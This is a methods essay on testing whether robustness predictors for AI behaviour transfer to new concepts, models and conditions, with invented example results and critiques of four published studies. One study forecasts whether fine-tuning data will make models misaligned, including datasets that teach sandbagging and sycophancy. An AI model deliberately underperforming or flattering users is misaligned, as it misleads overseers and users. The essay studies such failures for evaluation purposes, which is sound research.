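Cao's audit resampled whole tasks, which was right because several agents had attempted the same tasks, but it kept the agents fixed. His interval for the error on gpt-5-mini, 0.117 to 0.159, therefore describes how the error might vary with other tasks of the same kind, but not what error to expect on an eleventh agent. He also reports that the error had the same sign in all nine pairs that included gpt-5-mini. Those nine results are far from independent, because they come from the same agent's runs, scored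 by predictors that shared seven of their eight training agents.

### Averages that leave out the answer

Cross-validation can also make a harmless baseline correlate negatively with the truth. Suppose an evaluator leaves out one concept at a time and predicts its level from the average of the other 39. The 40 concept levels have a mean of 70. When sycophancy, at 62, is left out, the average of the rest rises to 70.2. When a concept at 78 is left out, it falls to 69.8. The prediction falls linearly as the level of the left-out concept rises, so its correlation with the truth is exactly −1.

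The baseline's predictions barely differ from one another, and its R² is only −0.05, so its errors are only slightly larger than those from predicting the overall mean. With five folds of 8 concepts, the correlation is around −0.32. A predictor that has weak features and mostly falls back on the training average will show some of this negative correlation. It can then score a worse correlation than an arbitrary guess, although its errors are smaller.

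The simplest precaution is to compare the predictor's squared errors with those of the overall mean on the same folds. If a correlation is necessary, the evaluator can calculate it within each fold, where the training average is constant, and then average across folds. This isn't possible when each fold contains only one concept.

The artefact does more damage when the average is an input. Giving each training cell the average of its concept's other cells, as some teams do to keep the cell's own score out of the feature, still leaks that score. In a full row of 30 cells, the average is (total − own score) / 29, so a flexible predictor that can identify the concept can learn to invert the formula and recover each training score exactly. It will fit the training data perfectly but do badly on test cells, whose scores can't be recovered from their averages. It is safer to divide the training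 cells into folds and compute each cell's concept average from the other folds, with a new random division for each refit, so that no single score can be recovered reliably.

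## What a report must show

Splits, baselines and controls help a reader only if the report includes their results. The report needs nine items.

| Item | Reader's question | Entry for the example grid |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | Does this cover my case? | New behaviours, same six models and five conditions |
| Map of cells | What is missing, and why? | All 1,200 cells, with a reason for each gap |
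| Split lists | Could I rerun the test? | The concepts, models and conditions in each fold |
| Score on every split | What was new to the predictor? | Random cells, and each axis held out |
| Identity baseline beside each score | How well would names alone do? | 0.35 on new concepts |
| Margin with a grouped interval | Could the advantage be luck? | Interval from resampling whole concepts |
| Control and placebo results | Can it memorise, and is the explanation right? | One result for each control |
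| Number of predictors tried | Is this the best of many? | Every variant, including abandoned ones |
| Results per concept and per model | Will it fail on the one I care about? | 40 errors and 6 margins |

The map should show the whole grid, because a percentage can hide a pattern. If 120 of the 1,200 cells are missing, the grid is 90 per cent complete, even if those 120 are half of the translation cells. The map should also distinguish cells that were never measured from cells that the team measured and then excluded. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) explains that a study that predicts autism is likely to look too accurate if it leaves out borderline cases, because those are often the hardest to diagnose.

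The split lists should name every concept in every fold. Publishing only the random seed is riskier, since the same seed can produce a different split after a software update.

### A results page for the example grid

Suppose a team compares two predictors, each given a written description of every concept and the names of the models and conditions. The embedding predictor feeds a text embedding of the description to a large set of decision trees. The wording predictor is a regression that first fits the wording feature, then stores what that feature leaves unexplained for each known concept.

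All the results below are invented. As in the earlier tables, the baseline scores assume exact averages.

| Invented result | Identity baseline | Embedding predictor | Wording predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², random cells | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| R², new concepts | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Margin on new concepts (95% interval) | – | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.05) | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) |
| R², new models | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
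| R², new conditions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| R², new concepts on new models | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| R², new concepts, descriptions shuffled | – | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| R², control target, random cells | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R², control target, new concepts | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Margin on placebo target, new concepts | – | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Root-mean-square error, new concepts, in points | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
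| New-concept scores inside 90% intervals | 57% | 55% | 66% |
| Average error on the worst new concept, in points | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| New concepts predicted worse than by the baseline | – | 22 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Margin by model, new concepts | – | −0.09 to −0.03 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Predictors tried | 1 | 50, chosen on random cells | 4, chosen inside the folds |

All three scores are equal on random cells, so they don't justify using anything more complicated than a table of averages. On new concepts, the embedding predictor scores 0.29, slightly below the identity baseline. Giving it the wrong descriptions barely changes that score, which suggests that it used the embeddings mainly to tell the concepts apart. The team also chose this predictor from 50 candidates based on the candidates' scores on random cells, where memorising works well.

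The wording predictor has a margin of 0.20 on new concepts, which disappears when the team shuffles the descriptions, so the feature probably carries information about robustness. But the interval from 40 concepts is too wide to establish whether the advantage is large or trivial. The predictor does worse than the baseline on 15 of the 40 concepts. This is roughly normal for a feature that explains 40 per cent of the concept variance, so a user shouldn't expect it to help with every behaviour.

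The control target doesn't distinguish the two predictors on random cells, because both can memorise known concepts. Only the wording predictor has useful information about new concepts.

The wording predictor has nearly the same margin on the placebo target (the score after rounding the model's weights) as on the real one. The team should therefore drop its explanation about wording, but it can still claim that the predictor transfers to new concepts.

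The scores of 0.65 on new models and 0.70 on new conditions are higher than 0.55, but names alone do equally well in those two tests. The wording predictor also does not meet the example claim, which required its average error to be at least 1 point smaller than that of a straight line fitted to the original scores. That line has a higher R², at 0.58.

### Ranking, calibration and absolute error

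A predictor can rank new cases correctly and still get every score wrong. Suppose a new language lowers every behaviour's score by 12 points more than the languages in the training data did. A predictor might put 50 behaviours in the right order while overestimating each score by 12 points. A team could still safely use it to choose the 10 most fragile behaviours for testing, but it could mislead a team checking whether refusal stays above 65 per cent.

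A predictor is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can fail even when the predictions transfer. Both predictors in the table have 90 per cent intervals of 6.4 points either side of each prediction, based on their errors on random cells. The wording predictor's errors are larger on new concepts, so only 66 per cent of scores there fall inside its intervals. Basing the intervals on errors on held-out concepts would widen them to 11 points either side and bring that figure back to 90 per cent. Good calibration isn't enough on its own, because a predictor that always answers "70, give or take 16" is well calibrated on the example grid but doesn't distinguish one behaviour from another.

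Cao measures calibration by subtracting the share of forecasts that come true from their average confidence. With a gap of 0.14, forecasts made with 95 per cent confidence would come true only 81 per cent of the time. Such a gap could arise because a new agent succeeds less often than the training agents did. Cao adjusted for each agent's actual success rate, and the two large errors described earlier remained, so different success rates don't fully explain them. The adjustment can only be used for diagnosis, because it needs the outcomes the predictor is supposed to forecast.

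Those two errors are also a good reason to report results by group, because the typical difference between agents did not reveal them. In the example grid, a pooled margin of 0.20 could mean 0.20 on every model, or 0.30 on five models and −0.30 on the sixth. Someone who uses only the sixth model would be better off with the identity baseline. Because noise exaggerates the worst group's error, the report should also give that group's size and interval.

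### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Fills missing cells" | Accurate predictions on cells hidden in the same pattern as the real gaps |
| "Transfers to new concepts" | A margin on whole held-out concepts, with an interval above zero |
| "Transfers to new kinds of concept" | The same, with whole families held out |
| "Transfers to new models" | A margin on held-out models, with related models kept together |
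| "Transfers to new concepts on new models" | A margin with both axes held out at once |
| "Works because of wording" | The evidence for transfer, plus a placebo target that the predictor fails to predict |

All three columns of the results table would justify the claim "fills missing cells". Only the wording predictor justifies "transfers to new concepts", and the team should add "on these six models and five conditions". The margin of 0.20 holds when both the concept and the model are new, which is encouraging, but six models are too few for a general claim. If the margin is positive on all six, the team can write "beat the baseline on each of six held-out models". That would be only moderate evidence about a seventh model, because six coin tosses all come up heads once in 64 attempts on average, and the six results aren't fully independent.

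*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes claims about a particular fitted model from claims about the procedure that produced it. Five-fold cross-validation on 40 concepts tests five versions of a predictor, each fitted to 32 concepts. Teams usually release a version fitted to all 40, which nobody has tested. Cross-validation can therefore support the claim that the method transfers, but claiming that the released predictor transfers requires testing that version on new concepts.

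### What existing guidance asks for

Existing guidance covers much of the list of nine items, but it mostly assumes a simpler dataset than a crossed grid.

Of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage, the one that matters most here is dependence between training and test cases. They count this as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. By this rule, a score on random cells is valid evidence that a predictor can fill gaps in the grid, but leakage makes it unreliable as evidence of transfer to new concepts. Each cell in the example grid shares its concept with 29 other cells, its model with 199 and its condition with 239. The team therefore can't use the rule to choose a split until it says which of these its users will already know. The taxonomy also has no category for a split that is free of leakage but on which a lookup of names scores as well as the predictor.

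To catch leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to fill in an information sheet of 21 questions. They tested the idea on studies that predict civil wars. Every study that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression contained leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better. In their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they say that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, but that the sheets would have exposed each one. They already knew about the errors, so this is weaker evidence that the sheets would expose unknown ones.

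REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientific claims based on machine learning, comes closest to the list above. Researchers who follow it report the population that the claim covers, the splits, how they chose a model, how they handled dependent cases, the uncertainty, and the contexts where the result probably won't hold. They also report the number of individuals separately from the number of rows, so a team using the example grid would state that it has 40 concepts as well as 1,200 cells.

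Even so, a team could complete REFORMS and report results only for random cells. The checklist includes "appropriate baselines" but doesn't name an identity baseline, and it doesn't include controls or placebos. It requires the percentage of missing data, but not a map of where data are missing.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria. They found that 14 neither repeated their evaluations nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty, and that 17 had no script that made it easy to reproduce the published results. One criterion is whether a benchmark reports the score that random guessing would get. That standard is far too low for a robustness predictor, because simply looking up names easily beats random guessing. *BetterBench* mainly concerns benchmarks that score AI models directly, so its criteria don't cover how to divide a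 grid between fitting and testing. It also weights all criteria equally, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could raise their scores by meeting only the easy ones.

Standards bodies have also begun to issue guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim. If they refine a procedure over several rounds, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Readers could also use such a log to count the predictors tried. The document does not cover how to interpret results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which probably include tests of sycophancy and refusal.

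The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, recommends mixed models, a type of regression that can divide the variance in scores among its sources. NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For an evaluation grid, the same division would let readers calculate how well names alone could predict scores on each split. But the report is meant for measuring the accuracy of tested models, so a team predicting untested cells would still need to hold concepts out.

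### Releasing the cells or sealing them

Readers need every cell to check a result fully, but a concept can't serve as a sealed test once its scores are public. Offering to share the data on request is a poor compromise. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 1,792 papers that had promised to do so, 1,669 of which didn't.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a gain is real, because the owner of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring, as Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken*. They propose PeerBench, a system that keeps test items secret until use. The people who supply the items first publish a hash of each one, a short code that would change if anyone altered the item. They later reveal a random sample for others to check. Each round, PeerBench retires some items, releases them for research and stops counting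 them towards new scores. It is meant to supplement open benchmarks, and so far it is a proposal with a prototype.

A similar plan could work for an evaluation grid. The organisers would publish all 1,200 cells for the 40 example concepts and seal another 40 concepts. Each year they would release 10 of the sealed concepts with all their scores and measure 10 new ones, which would require 10 × 30 = 300 new cells. Thirty sealed concepts would stay the same each year, which would help the organisers compare results between years. An independent auditor could also check all the sealed cells without publishing them.

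Three details could defeat the plan:

- A hash of a single score hides almost nothing. A refusal rate in whole per cents has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and find the match. The organisers should add a long random string to each score before hashing it, and reveal the string when the concept retires.
- Sealing only the scores isn't enough if the prompts are public and anyone can use the models, because a team could measure the cells itself. The organisers need to keep the descriptions and prompts secret too, and run each team's code on them.
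- Results for each sealed concept can reveal its level. If a team predicts 70 for every cell and learns that its predictions for one concept were 8 points too high on average, it knows that the concept's average is 62. It could learn all 40 levels from one submission.

The last problem conflicts with the need to report results per concept. Until a concept is retired, the organisers can publish its error without its name, in a sorted list rounded to the nearest few points. Readers can then see how bad the worst cases are, and later learn which concepts they were. The organisers should also withhold the direction of each error and reject submissions that give every cell the same value.

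## Published robustness predictors examined

Four recent studies predict how models behave under changed conditions. Three fit a predictor to measured outcomes, then test it on new models and training data, new steering concepts, or new designs for an AI agent's memory. The fourth compares ready-made formulas that estimate a classifier's accuracy without labelled test data.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

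Chen and colleagues make the most ambitious claim of the four. They say a forecaster can estimate, before any fine-tuning, whether a dataset will make a model misbehave in a particular way, even if that model is stronger than any the forecaster learned from.

A set of 200 multiple-choice questions measures each failure mode. Each question has exactly one misaligned answer, and the model answers it 20 times. A failure mode counts as "emerged" if misaligned answers become significantly more common after fine-tuning and the increase exceeds the same model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless data.

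Their forecaster combines four signals:

- Base rate: how often the failure mode emerged in the training cells.
- Coherence: a language model's rating of how deliberately the dataset pushes towards this failure mode, based on another language model's audit of the data.
- Spillover: the dataset's highest coherence rating for any failure mode. They include it because data with one bad habit often produce several.
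- Starting rate: how often the target model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

With each signal rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fitted logistic regression is:

log odds of emergence = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spillover − 0.19 × starting rate

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. Raising coherence and spillover together by one standard deviation takes it to 48 per cent, and raising the base rate alone takes it to 27 per cent. Raising the starting rate, the only signal that depends on the target model, lowers it to 10 per cent. Coherence and spillover have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate them well, and the negative weight on coherence doesn't mean that coherent bad data are safer. The forecaster does just as well without coherence.

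### What the test set holds out

The test set pairs 5 models with 9 datasets, all absent from the training cells. Chen and colleagues ran only 27 of the 45 pairs, which gave 426 cells, 95 of them positive. They held out the strongest models because a developer would want to forecast a new model's behaviour from existing, weaker ones.

The test models are modestly stronger than the training models, scoring about 24 to 37 on a public index of ability, compared with 9 to 23. The training set also includes smaller models from the same families as GPT-4.1, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3 Super. This overlap probably matters less than usual, because the forecaster uses so little information about the model.

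The datasets are a harder test in one respect, because two of them teach sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and sycophancy, which no training dataset targets. But six of the nine are versions of one conversation corpus, UltraChat, with sycophantic examples making up 0 to 50 per cent of the rows. The test therefore covers about four separate sources of data.

### Every baseline, and the margin

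Chen and colleagues compare the forecaster with an unusually wide range of alternatives.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Constant forecasts of 0, 0.5 or 1, and random guessing | 0.50 |
| Inkling, an open-weights language model, fine-tuned on written reasoning | 0.542 |
| Inkling without fine-tuning | 0.553 |
| 17 frontier language models, prompted | 0.48 to 0.65 |
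| Inkling fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.682 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 |
| Three frontier models, also shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Four-signal forecaster | 0.801 |

They also tried two majority votes, and the four-signal forecaster beat both. One vote predicts emergence if most of the training models fine-tuned on the same data developed the failure, and the other predicts it if the failure mode emerged in most training cells.

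The most useful comparison is with the base rate. The model and the dataset are both new in this split, so a lookup can use only the failure mode's name, which makes the base rate the identity baseline. The base rate beats every prompted language model and even the language model fine-tuned on outcomes. The forecaster scores 0.797 when fitted to the training cells alone, which is 0.084 above the base rate.

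Of the 426 cells, 95 are positive, so the outcome has a variance of 0.173. The forecaster has a mean squared error, or Brier score, of 0.134 and explains about 23 per cent of that variance. The base rate has a Brier score of 0.153 and explains about 12 per cent. The forecaster is clearly useful, but it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

Some of the comparisons are fairer than others. The models shown weaker models' results lost even though they had the advantage of seeing what happened when other models trained on the test data. The version of Inkling trained on written reasoning was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to a good forecast, which removed two-thirds of the positive cases but few of the negative ones. They acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't show that reasoning is unhelpful.

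### A forecast about the dataset, not the model

Chen and colleagues centred the forecaster on the data because the variance analysis described earlier attributed 0.33 of the variance to the dataset and 0.19 to the model. The analysis fits a separate average for each pairing of dataset and failure mode, and for each pairing of model and failure mode. With about 2,300 training cells, fitting that many averages to pure noise would still give shares of about 0.13 for the dataset and 0.08 for the model. The dataset probably does matter most, but 0.33 is an upper bound on its share, as they acknowledge.

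The forecaster's accuracy has a similar pattern. Reading the data lets the forecaster rank datasets within a failure mode, which the base rate can't do. Within a dataset, the base rate and starting rate together score 0.841, and reading the data doesn't improve that score. For a fixed dataset and failure mode, only the starting rate can distinguish one model from another, and its effect is no longer significant after accounting for cells that share a dataset.

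They accept this criticism, describing the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. That is enough for a developer who wants to screen datasets. But its success on the five test models means that the hazards carried over from weaker models, and doesn't show that the forecaster can predict which model is more susceptible.

### Controls and alternative splits

Chen and colleagues used a harmless health dataset both to set the threshold for emergence and as a test dataset. To check for this leak, they removed the dataset from the threshold calculation, which changed 8 of the 426 labels and moved AUROC from 0.797 to 0.799. Simulated resampling flipped only about 2 per cent of the labels, so label noise isn't a serious problem either.

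The study included no control target, placebo target or placebo features. Removing both signals that depend on reading the data lowers AUROC to 0.736, which is good evidence that reading the data helps. A placebo would be a stricter check on why it helps, such as giving each dataset another dataset's audit report and refitting the forecaster.

The main AUROC interval, 0.774 to 0.827 (one standard error either side of 0.801), is too narrow because it comes from resampling the 426 cells as though they were independent. Across 200 random splits that also held out both models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The paper attributes this spread to interactions between models and datasets rather than to an unstable forecaster, but someone with a new batch of datasets still faces that uncertainty. Pooled cross-validation gave 0.801 with about an eighth of the spread,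 but each repeat scored the same cells, so the narrower range doesn't make results on new data any more certain.

In another experiment, they used the forecaster's signals to remove suspect rows from UltraChat, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest, and had another model audit its behaviour in long conversations. Resampling whole failure modes widened the intervals by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3, which left no clear difference between training on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering did reduce misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but deleting the same number of rows at random reduced it more on GPT-4.1. Nobody has yet shown that the forecasts extend beyond multiple-choice answers to open-ended behaviour.

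### No new failure mode

All 16 failure modes appear in both the training and the test cells, so the benchmark doesn't test transfer to new failure modes. This matters because one of the four signals is each failure mode's base rate in training, which a new failure mode wouldn't have.

An ablation gives a rough estimate of how much the predictor relies on the base rate. Without it, AUROC falls from 0.797 to 0.655, about the same as the best prompted language model's score, and the share of variance explained falls to about 5 per cent. No other signal is nearly as important. Failure modes account for little of the variance in the training cells, but separating common failures from rare ones accounts for much of the score on the test cells.

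Ranking datasets by their risk of causing a new failure might still work. The spillover signal is the same for every failure mode, and a base rate doesn't help with ranking within one failure mode. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this in future work by withholding failure modes. The test would take 16 refits, one for each omitted failure mode, and no new fine-tuning of the target models. The spillover rating would also have to exclude each omitted failure mode.

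For now, the design supports at most the claim that the forecaster can screen new datasets of about 1,000 examples for 16 known failure modes. This applies to failure modes measured by multiple-choice questions, on models somewhat stronger than those the forecaster was fitted to. The forecaster beats the base rate, but about four sources of test data are too few to estimate the margin precisely.

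### Predicting whether steering will work

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* holds out concepts. It claims that a model's internal states during the first few tokens reveal whether a steering attempt will be too weak, succeed, or be so strong that the answer becomes incoherent. Using the predictor therefore requires generating only the first few tokens of the steered answer.

The grid covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small language models and two steering methods. The first method uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept, at 45 strengths. The second uses the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept, at 18 strengths. This gives 150 × 50 × 3 × 63 = 1,417,500 outputs, but they cover only 150 concepts. A language model labelled the outputs, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600.

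The researchers trained the predictor on 120 concepts and held out 30 for testing. They also held out some prompts for the 120 training concepts. The predictor is a set of decision trees that uses three groups of features. Geometry features measure how far steering has moved the internal states, and in what direction. Dynamics features measure how that movement changes from token to token. Condition features are the steering strength and the length of the steering vector. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, averaged over the six combinations of model and steering method.

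| Features | Known concepts, new prompts | Unseen concepts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 72.1 | 69.5 | 2.6 |
| Dynamics | 67.4 | 66.0 | 1.4 |
| Conditions | 68.4 | 56.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 75.6 | 68.6 | 7.0 |

The condition features come close to an identity baseline. Each concept has one steering vector for a given model and method, so the vector's length can identify the concept, as average prompt length did in the example grid. On known concepts, geometry beats the condition features by less than 4 points, and for one model and method the two condition features beat the full set. On unseen concepts, geometry leads by 13 points.

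Using all the features gave the best score in five of six combinations on known concepts, but geometry features alone did better in four of six on unseen ones. The researchers attribute this to the other feature groups capturing regularities specific to each concept. They still use all the features by default, because the full set is never far from the best, and recommend geometry alone when transfer is the priority. The differences on unseen concepts are only 1 to 3 points, and with 30 test concepts, some could be due to chance.

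### Single states against propagation

A simpler approach is to train a linear probe on one internal state, taken from one token and one layer. On known concepts, a probe at the best of the 28 positions tested did about as well as the full predictor, and better at predicting classifier-based steering. On unseen concepts, the full predictor did better in five of six combinations.

They say this is because a single state mixes the concept with the effect of steering, whereas their features compare steered and unsteered states. The comparison measures how the intervention spreads through the model, which should depend less on the concept. They also point out that the best position for a probe varies with the model, the method and the split, so a user would need labelled data to find it.

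The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the single-state probes lose roughly 9 to 13 points on unseen concepts. The full predictor does not do much better with steering based on average activations, where it loses 7 to 12 points. Its stability advantage comes mostly from classifier-based steering, where it loses only 3 to 6. Geometry alone loses 2 to 4 points throughout, so it supports the explanation better than the full predictor does.

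The comparison also changes both the features and the algorithm, since the probes are linear and the full predictor uses trees. A matched control would use the same algorithm for both kinds of feature.

The unseen concepts aren't all very new. The list includes closely related pairs, such as "response with emojis" and "response with at least one emoji per sentence", or "exactly 3 bullet points" and "exactly 5 bullet points". The researchers held out 10 of the 50 concepts at each level of abstraction. If a test concept has one such relative at its level, there is an 82 per cent chance (40/49) that the relative is in the training set. Holding out groups of related concepts would be a better test.

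Searching for a good steering strength also takes far fewer tokens with the predictor. Trying up to 20 strengths in the order the predictor ranks them reached about 98 per cent of the success rate of an exhaustive search, with about 11 per cent of the tokens. For a new concept, a lookup would try strengths in order of their average success on the training concepts. None of the five search baselines does this, so some of the saving might be available without a predictor.

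The design supports the claim that the predictor transfers to new concepts of familiar kinds on the same three models. The researchers warn that using three small models and two steering methods may limit how far the results generalise. Success is also the hardest outcome to predict, and the predictor misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successful attempts as too weak.

### Warning signs in an agent's memory

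Some AI agents keep written notes from earlier tasks and read them during later ones. The agents' accuracy can fall as the notes accumulate, and one theory is that the notes become too similar for the agent to find the right one. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* tests whether rising similarity can be used to predict a fall in accuracy before it happens. The researchers registered 14 statistics of the stored notes and a criterion for success before matching the statistics to accuracy at each checkpoint.

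The data are 805 snapshots of memory from 154 runs, covering 13 memory methods and six experimental settings. Only 82 runs had both a usable record of the notes and matching accuracy scores. The criterion required at least one statistic to change before accuracy did, after correction for multiple tests. It also required average similarity to add information beyond the number of notes and their total length.

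Neither condition held. Average similarity had a median lead of zero. The distance from each note to its nearest neighbour changed a median of 50 tasks before accuracy (p = 0.0053), but correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.105. In a secondary analysis with a looser definition of decline, several statistics gave a significant early warning. However, the number of notes changed just as early as the nearest-neighbour distance, so this analysis did not show that the distance gives an earlier warning than a simple count.

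The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether accuracy would soon fall below that of the same agent without memory. They held out whole environments, experimental arms or memory methods. The table gives AUROC for predictions two checkpoints ahead.

| Held out | Geometry of the notes | Number of notes | All features, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.613 | 0.642 | 0.544 |
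| Experimental arm | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| Memory method | 0.650 | 0.663 | 0.531 |

They also made predictions one and five checkpoints ahead. Geometry beat a plain count of the notes in only two of the nine comparisons, both of which held out experimental arms.

With whole memory methods held out, the boosted trees scored 0.495, 0.531 and 0.473 at one, two and five checkpoints ahead. None of these scores differed significantly from chance in permutation tests (smallest p-value 0.545). The tests covered only the trees with all features, so they don't show that the 0.650 for geometry is also due to chance. The scores show only that geometry did no better than counting.

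A follow-up analysis suggests where scores like 0.650 could come from. The researchers held out one run at a time and shuffled the outcomes within each run, which kept each run's failure rate but removed any information about timing. The standard features had an AUROC of 0.687 on the real outcomes and an average of 0.686 on the shuffled ones, so the classifier may have memorised the grid, learning only which runs fail often. Comparing the real score only with chance (0.5) would have suggested modest success.

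The last test applied the trained classifiers unchanged to runs of up to 5,000 tasks in a new environment. The classifiers raised alarms in 57 per cent of decisions about memories with a size limit, although none of those memories collapsed. After one unlimited memory had failed completely, they raised alarms in only 18 per cent of decisions.

This is a harsh test of the theory about similar notes, because the unlimited memory failed when its notes no longer fitted into the model's input, and a classifier that looked for crowding could not be expected to detect that. Extrapolating the early growth in note length predicted the failure to within about 2 per cent. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been partly right, since the classifiers had learned to predict any fall in performance below that of the agent without memory, not just a collapse.

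The null result is convincing evidence that these statistics don't provide a practical warning that works across memory designs. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because the registered test could compare at most 18 runs for any statistic. The researchers say the result doesn't rule out every effect of structure.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) examine methods that estimate a trained classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. They found earlier evaluations inconsistent and too dependent on a few datasets, so they assembled 29 shifted datasets, 1,444 trained models and 10 algorithms. Most of the datasets contain images, and two contain text.

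The algorithms don't learn from a table of measured robustness scores, so they can't memorise one. One method finds a confidence threshold on familiar labelled data and uses the share of new cases above it as the predicted accuracy. Another bases its prediction on how often different models agree. The risk is that researchers developed these methods on a narrow range of shifts, so the benchmark works as an informal test on new conditions.

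For each dataset, Yu and colleagues rank the models by predicted score and correlate that ranking with the ranking by true accuracy. They call an algorithm effective if the correlation exceeds 0.7. The table gives the range across the datasets in each group.

| Type of shift | Datasets | Average correlation of the algorithms | Effective algorithms, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | 4 | 0.47 to 0.75 | 2 to 9 |
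| Style | 5 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 2 to 5 |
| Data collection | 8 | 0.19 to 0.57 | 1 to 5 |
| Background | 2 | 0.06 to 0.71 | 1 to 9 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.16 to 0.62 | 0 to 5 |
| Time or region | 2 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 3 to 4 |
| Laboratory batch | 1 | 0.31 | 6 |
| Images chosen to fool a model | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Demographics | 3 | −0.25 to 0.12 | 0 to 2 |

(The counts use the published correlations. For the two text datasets, the paper's own count is one higher.)

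Yu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that current algorithms handle artificial corruption well but generally fail on natural shifts. Nine algorithms were effective on one natural dataset with changed backgrounds, while only two were effective on a corrupted version of small ImageNet pictures. The method based on agreement between models was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other, but no method was effective on all of them.

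The worst failures occurred on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually appears with the correct answer. In one set of portraits, most people with blond hair are women, so models learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair and confidently misclassify blond men. On that dataset, one algorithm had a correlation of −0.92, so a user who followed its ranking would choose some of the worst models.

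Yu and colleagues tested this explanation on subgroups without such a misleading feature, the seven object classes of an image dataset with varied styles. For five algorithms, the average correlation within each class was 0.64 to 0.79, so analysing a subgroup doesn't by itself cause the failure. This test acts as a control for their explanation, though it also changes the dataset.

### What a ranking leaves out

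Yu and colleagues use rank correlation within one dataset, which can help a user choose among models but doesn't show whether the best model will be 90 or 50 per cent accurate. They chose it because few of the methods predict accuracy directly, and because R² is sensitive to outliers and can be high even when a ranking is backwards. They also rank models with different architectures together. Earlier papers often compared only models of the same architecture, which Yu and colleagues consider less realistic, and obtained correlations above 0.95.

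The main results omit an obvious baseline, accuracy on the original data. The method already requires a labelled validation set, so this accuracy can be computed without more data. Miller and colleagues found that it almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, which is one of the 29 datasets used here. Four algorithms have correlations above 0.95 on another of the 29, a new version of ImageNet's test set, but their scores may add nothing to a ranking by original accuracy.

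For some datasets, there is also less evidence than the number of models suggests. Each of the three datasets with misleading features has 30 models, made by combining two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. If seeds make little difference, a correlation across these 30 models provides about as much evidence as one across six. With six independent models, a useless algorithm would exceed a correlation of 0.7 about 7 per cent of the time, so if only one of ten algorithms does so, that is weak evidence that it works.

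The benchmark is therefore evidence that several methods can rank classifiers under many kinds of shift, and that methods that do well on artificial corruption can fail badly under other shifts. It does not establish whether any of them predicts robustness better than original accuracy does.

### The four designs compared

| | Misalignment forecasts | Steering | Agent memory | Accuracy without labels |
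|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether fine-tuning increases a failure mode | Too weak, successful or too strong | Accuracy below that of an agent without memory | Ranking of models by accuracy |
| Size | 17 models, 32 datasets, 16 failure modes | 150 concepts, 50 prompts, 3 models | 13 memory methods, 6 settings, 805 snapshots | 1,444 models, 29 datasets, 10 algorithms |
| New in the test | Models and datasets together | Concepts | Environments, arms or memory methods, and a later test in a new environment | Kinds of shift, informally |
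| Main gap in the split | No new failure mode | No new model in the main test | Few usable runs | No predictor fitted to the grid |
| Simplest strong baseline | Base rate | Steering strength and vector length | Number of notes | Original accuracy, missing from the main results |
| Control or placebo | None | None in the main results | Outcomes shuffled within folds and within runs | Subgroups without a misleading feature |
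| Main result | AUROC 0.801, against 0.713 for the base rate | Geometry features lose 2.6 points on unseen concepts | Geometry no better than counting notes | No algorithm effective on every dataset |
| Strongest supported claim | Screens new datasets for known failure modes | Transfers to new concepts of familiar kinds | These statistics give no dependable warning across memory designs | Some methods rank models well under many shifts, but not all |
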